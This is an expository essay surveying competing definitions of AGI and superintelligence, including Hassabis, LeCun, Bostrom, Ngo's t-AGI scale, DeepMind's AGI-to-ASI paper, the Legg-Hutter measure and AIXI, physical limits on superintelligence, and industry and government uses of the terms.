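Hassabis sets a high bar because the human brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. He thinks we can't be sure a machine is fully general until it matches everything we know brains can do, as shown by the achievements of the whole species, not just of any one person.

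One could defend this on the grounds that people share a brain design, so Einstein's achievements are some evidence about the kind of mind everyone has. A new machine has no earlier machines of its kind whose achievements could count as evidence, so it has to demonstrate its ability directly. But we call people generally intelligent without waiting for them to invent a theory of gravity. Hassabis himself says it is incredible that minds evolved for hunting and gathering could build telescopes and jets. That is incredible mostly because of the adaptability it required, and a machine could demonstrate adaptability at a level far below Einstein's.

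The test would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a model might fail because it had read too little rather than because it lacked imagination. Examiners who know the answer would have to avoid hinting at it. A clear pass would still be very strong evidence. Hassabis would also want several examples of real invention, such as a game as elegant as Go, followed by an exhaustive search for flaws.

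In remarks quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, Hassabis says that inventing scientific hypotheses was always his benchmark for AGI.

Hassabis's other main demand is consistency, which someone who prefers an ordinary-human bar can accept. He complains that a model can solve very hard olympiad problems and then fail at elementary mathematics when the question is worded slightly differently. A human mathematician wouldn't do that. But one of his examples is now out of date. He told Manyika that language models couldn't learn a new game, and in September Astra learned ARC Prize's games in fewer moves than people needed.

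### Does an average person matter enough?

One reader of the LessWrong post reversed its title, saying that if your AGI definition includes most humans, it sucks. He argued that all the interesting things humanity does are done by people with abilities most humans lack. He added that baby AGI by itself has little to do with the dangers people have been discussing under the name AGI.

His first point is exaggerated, since ordinary people raise children, run farms and keep hospitals open. But it is true of discoveries, and anyone who wants to know when AI will start making discoveries on its own needs a higher bar than the average person. The post's reply is that such a system is already called superintelligence. That is reasonable, but it means using "superintelligence" for a system that only equals the best humans.

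Exceptional ability matters a great deal, but it need not be part of the definition of generality. Einstein and his colleagues at the patent office could all read, plan a journey and learn a new procedure. He was far better than they were at one kind of thinking, which is a difference in performance rather than generality.

The argument about dangers is harder to answer. People who have read for years that AGI might kill everyone will think of that when told AGI has arrived. The post's author replied that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the scenario *AI 2027* attribute extinction to superintelligence, and asked for credible writers who attribute it to AGI. At least one does, since Rob Bensinger titled his 2023 essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. The objection is therefore right about what many readers will assume, but it is less convincing about what "AGI" originally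 meant, because Gubrud and Goertzel both treated human ability as the minimum.

The author also said that we shouldn't keep using a muddled term just to avoid changing its meaning, at least where we can easily say which meaning we intend. A speaker can avoid the problem by saying "AI can now reason about as well as an average person", which loses only the attention that the term attracts.

### Which ordinary human?

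A more technical objection is that "human" is not a fixed standard. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, points out that people differ by culture, upbringing, schooling and access to tools. Nobody has agreed on which tasks to compare, how to combine the results, or how much time and equipment the human and the machine may use. He concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a theoretical definition.

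The median adult sets too low a bar for some skills. Most adults can't evaluate an integral or read Japanese, so the median score on either is about zero, and a machine with no ability at either could match it. A commenter under the LessWrong post proposed comparing the machine with a median human who has had a month of training. Most people don't know the rules of chess, but after a month they might play at a rating of about 1000, a casual player's level. The post's author liked the idea, but preferred "appropriate training" to a fixed month and would give the machine the same training, since neither a machine nor a new employee could know an organisation's classified procedures in advance.

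This is an improvement because it removes the zeros. It also changes the standard from what a system can do to what it can learn. Morris and colleagues' comparison with skilled people avoids the zeros too, but it no longer sets the bar at an ordinary adult.

Under Majumdar's own definition, every claim of AGI must specify a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. He proves that the same system can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. The proof compares a mix that puts all the weight on a task the system passes with one that puts it all on a task the system fails.

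His proof doesn't establish his further claim that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can undo a system's status as AGI. Suppose a system has to succeed on 95% of tasks and currently fails 2%. Pushing its failures above 5% would require replacing about 3% of the mix with tasks it fails ((0.05 − 0.02) ÷ 0.98). Only a system already at the limit can lose its status through a tiny change. Changing the mix enough would also make any human professional fail, since the exam could consist only of tasks she can't do.

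It is still fair to ask people which humans and which tasks they mean. They can specify both and keep the comparison, as Burnell and colleagues plan to do with their sample of adults. The comparison remains sociological, but it can still be useful, just as teachers find it useful to say that a child reads at the level of a nine-year-old.

### Are people general at all?

Setting the bar at an ordinary human assumes that people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, disagrees. On a podcast in December 2025 he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people seem general to themselves but are highly specialised. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

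LeCun's favourite evidence that people lack general intelligence is chess, which he says they are bad at because they don't have enough memory to search through many possible sequences of moves. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) includes a shorter version of the argument, that a $30 gadget couldn't beat people at chess if they had general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people, and not compared with an ordinary computer program.

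They explain this by evolution. Natural selection made people good at what kept them alive, such as walking over rough ground and recognising objects. Those tasks feel easier to people than chess but are harder for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. If people judge how general their abilities are by the tasks they can do, they will not notice the ones they can't.

The chess example treats weak performance as a lack of generality. Carlsen's losses to a computer show that people play chess poorly by a machine's standards, not that they can't learn it. Evolution didn't prepare anyone for chess, yet millions of people play it. Hassabis made a related point when he said it was amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection and say that people can't adapt to many tasks *at a high level*. Their argument then depends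 on how high that level has to be, and they have taken their standard from the best machines.

Hassabis's other argument is weaker. He accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and said that the brain is an approximate Turing machine, which could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues rightly reply that people have little time and limited memory, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A cheap laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. Furthermore, a system that can carry out any procedure can't necessarily discover the right one.

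The two men disagree less about machines than the exchange suggests. LeCun told Manyika he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He said that people really mean human-level AI when they say AGI, and that he objects to the word "general". If someone uses "human-level AGI" to mean a system that can do what a person can, LeCun disputes only that word.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem shows

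LeCun, Goldfeder, Hassabis and Majumdar all appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem. In the version given in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), no learning method performs better than any other on average when all possible problems of a given type are weighted equally.

Suppose you have seen the sun rise on ten mornings and have to predict the eleventh. Only two possible eleven-day histories begin with ten sunrises, one in which the sun rises again and one in which it doesn't. If we give both equal weight, predicting a sunrise does no better than predicting darkness or tossing a coin. The same holds for every other pattern, so a method can outperform others only by assuming that some histories are more likely than others.

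The theorem shows that no learner can be good at everything, which counts against definitions that require success at every possible task. It does not show that people are specialised in any sense that matters here. Averaged over all possible problems, people and machines do no better than a coin toss. Since a physicist and a coin toss get the same score, this average is not a helpful way to judge which of them is general.

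Real-world problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* gives more weight to problems with short descriptions, and under that weighting some methods do beat others. The weighting favours structure in general, not any particular class of structured problem. This result holds in principle, since the methods with the best guarantees cannot be computed exactly. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds the practical argument that the problems we care about share a lot of structure, which neural networks happen to suit well.

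LeCun argues that every intelligence is specialised because almost everything is random by any measure of complexity. He is right about the numbers. Ten yes-or-no facts can be combined in 1,024 ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules that assign a yes or no to each combination. Fewer than one in 16 million of these rules can be described in under 1,000 bits. The rest are little more than long lists of arbitrary answers, which nobody could learn from examples, only memorise. If people's blind spots are mostly rules of this kind, people lose nothing by having them.

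Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorem's name for a separate argument, which is about energy budgets. A system with finite energy has less for each task as it takes on more of them, so a specialist should do better. This would follow if tasks had nothing in common, but a student who has learned algebra doesn't have to start again for physics. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete. We need experiments to find out which effect is larger, because no theorem settles it in advance. The best evidence for specialization is AlphaFold, which succeeded by concentrating on proteins.

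### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the field's goal. They think a goal should be achievable, consistent with its name, and possible to assess, and they argue that no existing definition of AGI meets all three criteria. In their view, the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is inconsistent with the name because human thinking isn't general. They consider the Legg-Hutter score unachievable because it covers every computable environment, and the definition in OpenAI's Charter impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing.

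The charge of inconsistency depends on a very literal reading of "general". We call a doctor a general practitioner because she treats a wide range of complaints, even though she doesn't perform brain surgery. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that the belief in human generality has led people to make imitating humans their goal. That risk is real, but it comes from confusing "human-level" with "human-like".

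They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's account of intelligence, but unlike him, they refuse to call it general and don't want to use human performance as the benchmark.

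For people who reject generality, they ask for a great deal of it. A system that could learn to beat humans at everything humans do, and more besides, would pass nearly every definition of AGI. Yet they also say that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. The two claims fit together if one learning method produces many specialists, with one copy trained on proteins and another on laundry. In that case the learning method is general, even if none of the finished systems are. Goldfeder and colleagues think that models which learn to predict how the world changes are a promising route to fast adaptation. (LeCun now chairs a company, AMI Labs, and says he is devoting all his efforts to models of this kind.)

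SAI also requires choosing a reference human. A system that "exceeds humans" at violin or surgery might exceed the median adult after a month of lessons or the best performer alive, and these are very different standards. If SAI means exceeding the best performer, it is the most demanding standard discussed so far.

Learning speed is also harder to assess than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. We can time how long a system takes to learn one task, but to compare two systems we need a list of tasks and a weight for each. Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify which tasks count as useful, though they criticize the Charter for much the same gap. Learning speed also depends on preparation, as it did in the ARC games.

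A list of human abilities leaves out valuable work that no person can do, such as AlphaFold's protein structure predictions. Setting the bar at human level doesn't stop anyone from building systems for that work, but those systems get no credit for it on a scale like the AGI score.

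## How does superintelligence differ from human-level AGI?

A score that stops at human level has no room for a machine that leaves people far behind. Alan Turing worried about such a machine in 1951, decades before anyone wrote of AGI. If a machine could think, he warned, it might think more intelligently than we do, "and then where should we be?" (Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes the passage.)

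In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to explain how people can stay in charge of it. Many people leave out this condition when they quote him, but Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes it. Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would arrive before 2000.

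Good compared his machine with individuals. It would have to far surpass the best mathematician at mathematics and the best diplomat at diplomacy, but it wouldn't have to outdo a whole university.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom kept that comparison when he popularised the word "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in practically every field, including science, wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it more loosely, as intellects that "greatly outperform" the best current human minds across many very general domains. Wilks, a computer scientist, notes that Bostrom concedes this is vague. The definition rules out pocket calculators and chess programs, but it doesn't specify how much better than humans an intellect must be.

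### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that perform far better together than any existing system, including today's companies and research fields.
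- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and also much smarter, so it can solve problems that people in practice can't solve at all. Bostrom compares its advantage over us to ours over other animals.

The reading group's example of looking up a fact online shows why the form of superintelligence matters. Someone who works ten times as fast finds the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one person would. But if the job were to check ten thousand invoices, the ten people would do about as well as the fast worker. Neither speed nor numbers would help much if no human could understand the answer.

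One reader in *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a discussion of the same chapter, doubted that quality is a separate form. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of any computation, so perhaps a quality superintelligence is only a very fast one. This is true in principle, but someone would first have to find the right steps, and a person doing one step per second would need about 32 years for a billion steps, which a modern processor does in about a second.

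Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. Wilks finds this odd. He says AI improved because of better theories, better algorithms and larger capacity, rather than because processors became enormously faster. That history is fair, but it doesn't quite answer Bostrom's claim, because a faster processor doesn't do research. A mind that thought like a good AI researcher, but a thousand times as fast, would do a thousand years of thinking in a year. It might well find a better algorithm in that time, unless it spent most of the year waiting for experiments.

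Adding more minds may speed up discovery less than one would expect. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that the world has far more scientists than in Newton's day but not many Newtons. Using four lists of major advances, he estimated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Such lists would tend to show a fall like this anyway, because people remember only a limited number of discoveries from each generation. Another commenter blamed the difficulty of the remaining problems, saying that each experiment he published on graphene, a one-atom-thick form of carbon, was much harder than the last. On either explanation, doubling the number of minds would not double the discoveries.

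### How large is the gap?

Bostrom's definitions give no sense of scale, but a long paper from Google DeepMind does. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, who include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, define AGI as a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning the median human on most cognitive tasks. (They equate this with "Competent AGI" on the DeepMind scale, which is actually somewhat stricter.)

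They define ASI as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. To make this more concrete, they suggest that it should at least:

- reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology of 2010
- do the same work in less time, perhaps by a factor of ten or more

The date limits which tools the experts can use. Without that limit, they could first build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so no machine could ever beat them.

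Ten thousand experts working for ten years do 100,000 person-years of work, and ten thousand is the low end of "tens of thousands". The ASI, working ten times as fast, does the same work in about a year. A human-level AGI working at a human pace does one person-year of work in that time. The ASI therefore does at least 100,000 times as much work, before accounting for the difference between an expert and an average person.

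Running 100,000 copies of the AGI wouldn't be enough to close the gap, because 100,000 average people can't replace a research field and some work can't be divided. Genewein and colleagues point out that an owner can copy an AI along with everything it has learned, pause it, or move it to a faster computer. They also allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. But suppose a ten-year project contains a long argument in which every step depends on the one before, and experts need all ten years to think it through. To finish in one year, the system would have to think faster or find a shorter way, and extra copies alone wouldn't be enough. So an ASI would probably need at least two of Bostrom's three advantages to meet this standard.

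Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to its performance. Chess programs have more or less reached this point, since a grandmaster's advice now adds little to the best of them. For intelligence in general, this would be an even higher bar, because people might still improve a system's results long after it had overtaken any group of humans working alone. Genewein and colleagues also worried that readers would take this definition to mean that humans had become useless, when someone would still have to decide which results were worth having.

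Neither definition is easy to test. A direct comparison would require a control group of tens of thousands of experts working for a decade with computers from 2010, which nobody will fund. Genewein and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to measure general intelligence above human level with any finite benchmark. In practice, people would have to judge a system by its achievements, such as doing in a year what a whole field had failed to do in ten.

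There is a wide range of capability between the two definitions. Genewein and colleagues write that a system that worked at expert level on a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, although it would not meet their definition of ASI.

| Standard | What the system must match or beat |
|---|---|
| AGI in *From AGI to ASI* | The median human at most cognitive tasks |
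| METR's AGI | Experts at the vast majority of non-physical work |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | The cleverest individual at every intellectual activity, by a wide margin |
| ASI in *From AGI to ASI* | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts at virtually everything |

METR's "AGI" therefore lies above DeepMind's, and Good's machine might not qualify as DeepMind's ASI.

### From an hour's work to a research field

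A wide range of ability lies between human-level AGI and superintelligence, so a scale that covers all of it is useful. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, proposed one based on time. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task.

A 1-second AGI has to be better than people at recognising objects in pictures or seeing whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-minute AGI has to be better at answering questions about a short text, and a 1-day AGI at negotiating business deals or reviewing scientific papers. The time limit applies only to the humans. The AI may take as long as it needs, though Ngo expects that a system able to do a task at all will usually do it cheaply.

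Ngo extends the comparison from individuals to groups. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* humans working together for time *t*. He usually thinks of superintelligence as beating all eight billion humans working together for one year. On the same scale, DeepMind's ASI corresponds to 10,000 or more people working for ten years. The table converts each standard into hours of human work, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours.

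| Standard | Humans to beat | Hours of work | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour AGI | One expert for an hour | 1 | Diagnose a patient, sit an exam |
| 1-month AGI | One expert for a month | About 170 | Found a startup, write an operating system |
| 1-year AGI | One expert for a year | 2,000 | Nearly any project one person can do |
| DeepMind's ASI | 10,000 experts for ten years | 200 million | The work of a research field |
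| Ngo's superintelligence | Eight billion people for a year | 16 trillion | Whatever humanity could do in a year |

An expert does 2,000 times as much work in a year as in an hour, and the work of a research field is 100,000 times as much as one expert's year. A system that progressed from doing well on exams to completing year-long projects could therefore still be less than halfway to DeepMind's ASI, even if we count in powers of ten.

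Hours of human labour are only a rough guide to how demanding the definitions at the top of the table are. Ngo's superintelligence has to outperform eight billion people working for one year, which is 80,000 times as much labour as the 10,000 experts working for ten years in DeepMind's definition. But most of the eight billion aren't experts, and nobody knows how to coordinate them. On a problem that takes a decade of consecutive steps, the 10,000 experts might do better than all eight billion people, who have only one year.

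Steven Byrnes, who defines AGI by the ability to figure things out, objected that a short task can depend on years of preparation. He gave the example of the physicist Edward Witten, who could answer in one second some questions about string theory that no AI of the time could answer at all. Ngo replied that questions about an expert's own research are cherry-picked, and that a fair comparison would include the research in the task. Byrnes also argued that tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) might both take a person a month. He expected language models to manage the summary soon but thought they would never manage the invention. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all such tasks at once, but he expected it to master them closer together in time than someone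 without his framework would expect.

The main weakness of the scale seems to be that "1-month AGI" is a useful label only if month-long tasks have something in common. Ngo thinks they do, because staying coherent over a long time is hard for both people and machines. Another commenter pointed out that becoming a surgeon takes far more than a year. Ngo argues that people can nearly always split long projects into parts, which works for proving a theorem but less well for training one person.

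In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years from 1-hour AGIs. (METR's time horizon uses human working time too, but it records how often a model succeeds at tasks of a given length, not whether it beats experts.)

### A formula with a ceiling

All these standards compare machines with people, and none defines intelligence itself. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on Bostrom's book, criticizes him for using three quite different conceptions of it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to write a definition that doesn't refer to humans. They took ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

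An agent here is anything that receives information and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever it interacts with, and sends it a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if she is right. With fair coins, she should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change her guess.

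The Legg-Hutter score combines performance in all such environments:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every environment *μ* in *E*

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent *π*.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment *μ*, so it lies between 0 and 1.
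- *K*(*μ*) is the algorithmic complexity of the environment (the length of its shortest program, as in Chollet's formula), in bits.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9, 0.2 and 0 in them scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/32 + 0, or about 0.23. An agent that earns 0.6, 0.9 and 1 scores only about 0.18, although it does much better in two of the three environments. The real score adds up results from infinitely many environments, so an agent has to do well in a wide range of them to score highly, but simple environments still count the most.

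Legg and Hutter had to weight environments unequally, because infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight. They gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so people score higher by using Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter wanted the same to be true of their measure.

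*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting also raises a practical concern, because a hospital or a law court takes a very long program to describe and so has almost no weight, yet people care about hospitals far more than about coin games. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Switching languages can change a program's length only by a limited amount, but a change of 20 bits alters an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could count only tasks of current or future human interest, though a strict limit would invalidate many of the theory's mathematical guarantees.

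The theory's main attraction is that we know what the most intelligent possible agent would do. Hutter called it AIXI. It works as follows:

1. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and considers simpler ones more likely.
2. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so that hypotheses which predicted the observation gain and the others lose.
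3. It chooses the action that leads to the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the hypotheses that remain.

The third step already favours trying something new when that is likely to reveal how to get more reward later, so AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. A specialist may beat AIXI in some environments, such as chess, but no agent has a higher average reward under the Legg-Hutter weights.

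Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need the complexity of every environment, and no program can calculate that in general. Approximations can improve with more computing power, but the simple ones need vastly more of it for each small gain. Because complexity can't be calculated in general, Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, found that turning the score into a practical test was not straightforward. We don't know the exact score of a person, Astra, or any imagined superintelligence.

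Genewein and colleagues therefore use the theory as a way to think about intelligence, not to measure it. They treat intelligence as a continuum on which AGI and ASI are two regions, and nothing special happens at human level. The continuum has an upper limit, since no agent can score above 1 or outscore AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings and has to learn by making mistakes.

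### Is superintelligence "godlike"?

The phrase "God-like AI", an odd description of an agent that starts out ignorant, became popular through an essay that Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, wrote for the *Financial Times* in April 2023. He called for a slower race towards AGI and warned that God-like AI could be "a force beyond our control or understanding", according to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). Hogarth also understood the hopes people place in such AI. A forum post titled *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* quotes his account of losing his sister to a brain tumour while the family hoped for a new treatment.

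One reader in a LessWrong thread on the essay liked it but thought the phrase sensationalist and counterproductive. The phrase is a vivid enough way to say that something might be far more powerful than us, but gods are usually supposed to be all-knowing and all-powerful, and a superintelligence could be neither. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply to it.

Physics sets limits on computing. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a region of a given size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information. Signals can't travel faster than light, which takes about 0.07 seconds to get halfway around the Earth. An ordinary processor goes through some 200 million cycles in that time, so distant parts of a mind spread over the planet would communicate slowly compared with how fast they compute.

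Some experiments can't be hurried. To find out whether patients are still alive five years after a treatment, researchers have to wait five years, unless they can simulate the human body accurately enough to do without the patients. A superintelligence could certainly choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but thinking faster wouldn't shorten the wait for results like these. This qualifies Bostrom's claim on Edge that a superintelligence could quickly develop all sorts of theoretically possible technologies. Under DeepMind's definition, an ASI is supposed to be perhaps ten times as fast as experts, which is impossible if the experts spent most of a ten-year project waiting. Such projects must be among the exceptions allowed by the definition's phrase "virtually all tasks".

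**Physical manipulation** is also slow and costly. Even with a perfect design for a power station, a person or machine still has to pour the concrete. And some arrangements of matter that we can describe can't be built with limited space and energy.

**Incomplete observation** would also limit a superintelligence. It can't know what nobody has measured, and measurements are never exact. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, instruments 1,000 times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

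**Computational complexity** limits what any computer can work out in a reasonable time. A lorry driver who has to visit 60 towns and return home has about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible routes, close to common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could check them all, and nobody knows a method guaranteed to find the shortest route quickly in every case. But these limits describe worst cases. The driver only needs a very good route, and existing programs can find one through thousands of towns.

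Finally, **logic** makes some things impossible to compute or prove. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable.

Most of these limits are far above anything people can do now. Genewein and colleagues caution that it is hard to infer from them whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. No known law of physics forbids a cure for ageing, but that doesn't mean there is one, or that a superintelligence would find it in a year. To predict such a feat, we would need to know a lot about the biology of ageing, not just about intelligence.

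It is just as hard to tell which tasks require superintelligence. According to Wilks, Bostrom's examples of what a superintelligence should be able to do included solving the "peptide folding problem", working out the shape a chain of amino acids takes. Wilks asked in 2019 how Bostrom could know that this required superintelligence. AlphaFold now does this work, though it can do little else.

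## Can human-level AGI be a target in its own right, or does superintelligence follow?

In principle, a company could build a machine about as capable as a person and stop there. Few of the companies able to try say this is their goal.

### Who is aiming at what?

OpenAI's Charter names AGI as the goal. But in January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim beyond it, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He didn't specify how capable that would have to be. OpenAI's more concrete target is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend) by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

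Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't name AGI as a goal. In its launch announcement, the company promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", again without defining the term.

Meta and Microsoft adopted the word "superintelligence" in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised "personal superintelligence" that would know its users well and help them reach their goals. This describes the system's purpose rather than its capability. Mustafa Suleyman, who led Microsoft's AI division, called for a "humanist superintelligence" that always serves people and works within limits, often in a single field such as medicine. A system that outperformed every doctor but did nothing else would be too narrow to count as ASI, as AlphaFold is.

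The US government now uses "superintelligence" even more loosely. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports. A week later he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the order, explains that for now the new term has the same meaning in federal law as the old one. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives the legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That includes spam filters. The order gave Trump's science adviser until late November to propose a new definition, which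 only Congress can turn into law.

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day he signed the order. The passages quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* don't define the term. The commitments for companies that develop frontier models are internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These commitments don't depend on whether a company's model is below human level or far above it.

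### Stopping short, or aiming elsewhere

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, uses the word in something closer to Bostrom's sense. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. By superintelligence it means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It doesn't ask anyone to stop building human-level AGI. (Read with the government's new vocabulary, the same demand would ban spam filters.)

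Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, would stop earlier. His essay *Keep the Future Human* argues for preventing the development of both AGI and superintelligence, partly by limiting the computing power that developers may use. But he sets a high bar for AGI. The essay's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and can acquire new skills and transfer them to new fields. He concedes that no human can do this. He defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms the collective expertise of humanity.

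Below full AGI, Aguirre places "expert-competitive" systems and, below those, "human-competitive" ones, which perform tasks as well as an average person. He thought the chatbots of early 2025 were already human-competitive, and he would keep such systems as "tool AI", provided people can guarantee control over them. So the machine he most wants to prevent is a tireless, autonomous combination of top experts, not the equivalent of a median adult. In his examples, a research hospital could use it to analyse every patient's data and design treatments, and a crime syndicate could use it to hack and blackmail thousands of victims at once.

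Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, thinks the AI industry is pursuing the wrong goal. In a passage that a reader of his newsletter quotes, he urges it to concentrate on "narrow, specialized A.I. tools engineered for particular problems" instead of one-size-fits-all systems. Another reader, who works on self-driving cars, adds that nobody wants an AI driver that gets bored and starts thinking about something else.

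Other readers were less persuaded. One pointed out that engineers had built narrow tools for 70 years, and that real problems rarely arrive neatly specified. He expects a general model to work out what the user wants and call on specialised tools. Another checked a study Marcus had cited to claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots brought little or no return. According to this reader, the 95% referred to task-specific tools, while 40% of general-purpose language models had succeeded. If that's right, the study is evidence against Marcus's advice. Marcus's argument seems strongest for valuable problems that are already well defined, such as protein folding, and weakest for the varied requests an office worker handles each day.

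### Why human level is an unlikely place to stop

A machine's abilities do not all reach human level at the same time. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics but zero for storing memories. Fixing only its memory would not have made it resemble an average person. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first human-level AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks.

Besides the ease of copying an AI or moving it to a faster computer, they list advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve:

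- They can take in and produce information faster. Language models already read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
- They can have a much larger working memory.
- Copies can share what they learn.

Copying a system and sharing what the copies learn matter most for someone who hopes to stop at human level. Suppose 1,000 copies each spend a month in a different law office and pool everything they learn. Each copy starts the second month with about 83 years of experience, while a human trainee has one month. In practice the pooling would be less complete, because a record of someone else's decisions doesn't always show what would have happened after a different choice. Today's language models also have trouble retaining their own experience.

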